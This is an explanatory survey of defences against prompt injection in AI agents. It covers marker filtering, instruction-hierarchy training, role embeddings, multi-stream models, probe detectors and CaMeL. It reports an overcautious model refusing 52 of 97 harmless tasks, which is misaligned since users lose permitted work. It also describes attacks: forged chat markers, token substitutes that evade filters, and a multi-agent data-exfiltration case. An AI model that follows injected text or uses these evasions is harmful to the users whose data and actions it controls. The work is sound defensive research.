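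Chat markers are hard to keep secret because they leak through models' output and faulty serving software. Borrowed templates also worked against all three closed models that Chang and colleagues tested, and a well-written message without chat markers can work about as well. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but it has to retrain a model to replace leaked markers, because the model learned them in training.

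OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. Suppose a prompt lists what each customer may see and leaves the model to apply the list. In OWASP's view, the main weakness is that the application has delegated its access checks to a model, and this weakness exists whether or not anyone reads the prompt. The argument applies at least as well to markers, which contain no sensitive information.

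In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. The centre argued that language models have no such internal boundary between instructions and data, and advised designers to limit the damage a model can do if an injection succeeds.

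The centre warns developers against relying on the model to separate instructions from data at all. This is much less hopeful than OpenAI's 2023 suggestion that explicit markers might eventually solve injections, and it goes further than OWASP's guidance against relying on a hidden prompt.

### Splitting, escaping and filtering

An operator can encode all outside text as ordinary tokens. If the code is correct and covers every channel, no reserved token in the prompt can have come from an attacker. When someone types a marker, the prompt grows by only a few tokens. The implementation needs care because the usual tokenizer option misses tool markers in many popular models.

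The guarantee covers token ids, but not whether the model obeys fake markers. Some models still often treated split markers as real ones. An attacker can also substitute ordinary tokens whose learned vectors are close to those of the reserved markers. Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker's search for such tokens and found them for three of the four model families. Zhu and colleagues had used the same idea in *MetaBreak* to get past filters for special tokens. An operator can't easily ban these substitutes because they are part of the ordinary vocabulary.

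Because the benefit of splitting varies so much between models, an operator should measure it on the model in use.

Escaping quotation marks and line breaks keeps text from ending the field that contains it. This reliably protects a program that follows the rules of the data format, but a language model isn't bound by those rules. Claude Opus 5 accepted forged messages in escaped JSON, though it had resisted them in YAML.

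All the surrounding software also has to escape text correctly. Edelman and colleagues found that AgentDojo's test program was vulnerable to injection. For more than 60% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks, they could make an attack succeed before the agent had done anything. They excluded these attacks from their results, which concern the models.

A filter that deletes or rejects known markers can stop exact copies, but it must also cover every variation the model would still accept.

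Other input defences add information instead of removing it. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its source clearer to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after that text. Developers can often add such methods to an existing agent without retraining the model. But as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, these methods generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

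### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's rules for untrusted text have become more explicit since the 2024 Model Spec. The February 2025 version gives no authority by default to tool outputs, file attachments or quoted text in any message. The model should treat instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. OpenAI also advises developers to put untrusted text in a dedicated block, or in YAML, JSON or XML. OpenAI still has to train the model to follow the spec.

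Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how well five models resist injections without an added defence. They used MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo, in which one agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialised agents. Each model faced 949 attack cases. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 36.1 |
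| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 0.0 |

The two newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly all the attacks. Better training against injections is a likely reason, though the models differ in many other ways. Flash Lite's low attack success rate is less impressive, because it completes only 27.8% of harmless tasks and so probably fails at many of the attacker's tasks too.

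Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero does not show general immunity. The benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and they cite a large competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. Edelman and colleagues' results support the warning, since GPT-5.4, the version before GPT-5.5, accepted every forged message in their simple test.

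Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist the forgeries in their paper if companies train on such examples. They consider this solution brittle because, in their experiments, training against one misleading cue barely helped with another.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. This count presumably includes runs with added defences, since the model completed 69.1% of the tasks without them. The researchers suggest that the model may associate features of AgentDojo with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

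### Attaching the role to each token

Several research designs label every token with its role, so the model doesn't have to infer roles from markers. The server tracks where each piece of text came from and can supply the role separately from the text, so nothing an attacker types can change it.

One defence is to add a role embedding, a learned vector that depends on the source of the text, to each token's own vector. The word "send" then has a slightly different representation in an instruction than in a web page. Wu and colleagues proposed a version of this called Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE).

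*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vector of each data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. It takes the numbers in the vector in pairs and turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, but the model needs further training to use it.

They trained three versions of each of six small open-weight models: a plain one with markers around instructions and data, one with ISE, and one with the rotation. The training data contained no attacks. On average across the models, the rotation lowered the success rate of attacks hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. ISE gave almost no improvement over the plain version, although Wu and colleagues had reported that it increased resistance.

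The researchers found a possible reason when they trained probes, like those of Ye and colleagues, to tell instructions from data. With both ISE and the rotation, the probes were perfectly accurate at the first layer. In later layers, their accuracy fell to about the plain model's level with ISE but stayed higher with the rotation.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the rotation affects behaviour. The researchers took a model trained with the rotation and removed the rotation from only the injected words. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

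The benefit is uneven. On Llama 2 7B, one set of attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time with the rotation and 44.3% without it. Most models remained about as useful as before, but Mistral 7B fell from 45.0% to 25.3% on one measure of instruction following. All the tests used a single exchange with two roles. Zverev and colleagues leave settings with several roles and many turns, such as agents, to future work.

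### Separate streams

In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the single sequence with several parallel streams, one for each role. At each step, the model can read a token from the user while adding a token to its answer. A learned vector identifies each stream, and each stream has its own position numbering. The format doesn't need markers to separate the roles, so an attacker has none to forge.

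To test security, the researchers trained two small base models with separate system, user and assistant streams. They trained comparison models on the same data in a single stream. The attacks arrived in the user stream, and the training again included no attacks.

Zverev et al. and Su et al. both tested Qwen2.5-7B and took their training data from the same collection. The table gives attack success rates for that model, in percent. In StruQ, the attacker puts an instruction in the data to print a certain word. In TensorTrust, the attacker tries to get past an access check without the code. In Gandalf, the attacker tries to extract a password.

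| Test | Plain model in *ASIDE* | With rotation | Single stream in *Multi-Stream LLMs* | With separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, injection after the data | 60.3 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 42.2 |
| TensorTrust | 56.7 | 44.2 | 75.6 | 54.8 |
| Gandalf | 65.4 | 46.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

Separate streams reduced attack success by more than 33 points on StruQ, but hardly at all on Gandalf. The figures don't show which design is better, because the comparison models differed by 16 to 32 points before either design was added. Zverev and colleagues gave their plain model markers and a prompt that identified the data, which may have made that model harder to attack.

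Su and colleagues say that separate streams enforce the instruction hierarchy, but the software enforces only which stream receives the text. The model still has to learn how much authority each stream has, and the Gandalf result shows how badly this learning can fail. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are small and had very little training compared with commercial ones.

Neither design has been thoroughly tested against forged chat markers. Both papers used a StruQ attack that puts a fake answer before the injected instruction to make the original task look finished. Of Zverev and colleagues' three versions, only ASIDE consistently gave some protection against it. But this attack imitates the application's text template, which is different from forging a reserved marker. Edelman and colleagues note that neither the work on role embeddings nor the work on separate streams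 tested forged special tokens.

The missing test matters for ASIDE because the method represents all special tokens as instructions. An operator would presumably still have to keep typed markers from becoming special tokens. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to insert a token that the model treats as part of the instructions.

### Detecting a mistaken role

The server always has a record of each message's true role. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that compares this with the role the model assigns to the text. If the model takes part of a tool result to be from the user, the detector flags it.

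One defence is to ask the model who sent a passage. This caught every injection in a test of 1,000 conversations on each of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But when the injection included a sentence telling the model always to answer that the text came from a tool, the method caught none of the injections on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

The detector the researchers settled on is a linear probe that reads the model's internal values and scores each token for whether the model treats it as part of a tool result. They trained it on conversations with real markers but random tokens as content, so it couldn't learn to recognise a user's style or any particular attack. A single suspicious token is enough to flag a tool result, which prevents attackers from hiding a forged message in a lot of harmless text.

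On both models, the probe could catch more than 99% of the test injections with no false positives. It also caught every injection that contained the sentence about tools. It did better than probes trained on single messages or on examples of real injections.

The test used about 3,900 injections for Gemma and 6,700 for Qwen, all of which had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. It produced no false positives in 2,156 clean samples, but the true rate could still be about 0.14%, or roughly 1,400 false alarms in a million similar cases. The researchers also used these same samples to find the cutoff that gave this result, so a service that fixed its cutoff in advance might do slightly worse.

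The detector can't catch an injection that doesn't imitate another role. For example, a web page might say that the booking system requires a copy of the user's passport, and the agent might send one even though the model correctly identifies the request as coming from a web page. The detector would then have nothing to flag. The tests also don't show how well the probe would work against text designed to fool it.

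The probe needs access to the model's internal values, so only the provider or a company that hosts the model can run it. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions. It isn't clear whether those probes were active when Edelman and colleagues tested the model.

### Permissions and confirmation

Permissions limit what an agent can do even when the model processes a forged message as genuine. If an agent that summarises web pages has no tool for sending email, a forged message can't make it send any. This makes the agent less useful, because it also can't send email when the user wants it to. An attacker can still misuse whatever the agent is allowed to do, for example by making it write a false summary.

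The program that carries out the action has to do the checks. A system prompt that forbids payments above a certain amount only instructs the model, whereas a payment service that rejects such payments enforces the limit even if the model requests one.

The program can ask the user to confirm actions that are sometimes legitimate. It should take the recipient and amount of a payment from the actual request, not from a description written by the model, because a fooled model could describe a transfer to a stranger as a rent payment. If confirmations are frequent, people may tire of them and start approving them without reading.

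An assistant that manages email needs to read messages from strangers and send its own, so simple permissions can't protect it from a forged instruction. The software also has to control how strangers' text affects what the assistant does.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted data out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides this kind of control. It builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which gives planning and the reading of untrusted text to two separate models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

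1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
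4. The interpreter checks its security policies and sends the email.

The notes might contain a perfect forgery of a system message, ordering the assistant to send everything to a stranger. The second model might treat it as genuine, but that model can't send anything, and the planning model never receives the forgery. The attacker may be able to spoil the summary but can't add another email to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity, and it holds however well the attacker knows the chat format.

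An attacker could still do harm without adding a step. If the program looks up the colleague's address in the notes, a false address there could redirect the email to a stranger. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy (a small Python function) checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy could block the email because the stranger isn't allowed to read the notes.

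Someone has to write these policies, and CaMeL blocks only what the policies forbid. Untrusted data can also influence choices that the plan already contains. For example, a user might ask the assistant to accept an invitation if the notes mention a free lunch. Whoever wrote the notes can then decide whether the assistant accepts.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL.

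In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A coordinating agent gets the details from a database agent, has them summarised and passes the summary to a notification agent. The database contains an injected instruction to email the details to an outside address.

The first two agents follow the same plans with or without the injection. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, which treats the whole instruction as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model therefore reads the injected text as part of that request and adds an email to the outside address, even though the text contains no forged marker.

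The researchers also prove that this weakness affects any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass one tool's result on in a request to another agent. In every such hierarchy, some user request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan, so protecting each agent separately isn't enough.

The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of stored values, which that model can use by name but can't read. The interpreter rejects instructions that depend on a tool's output, so the separation doesn't rely on the sending model to behave correctly.

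On MultiAgentDojo, average attack success across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents had crossed from one agent to another as part of an instruction. The researchers ran these tests without security policies, so the results measure only the protection of the plan.

### What CaMeL costs

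CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can choose its next step after reading a result, but CaMeL's planner must be given the form of the result in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description to get reasonable performance. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" is especially awkward because the planner can't read the email.

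In AssetOpsBench, a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four others. On 112 tasks from this benchmark, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the strongest two.

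Using CaMeL on each agent reduced attack success against GPT-4.1 on MultiAgentDojo from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded on that benchmark even without CaMeL, so adding it reduced usefulness with no measured gain in security. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is that the model's training doesn't guarantee protection against attacks outside the benchmark. The loss of usefulness may be worth accepting for an agent that can move money or send private files, but it probably isn't for one that only answers questions about public web pages.
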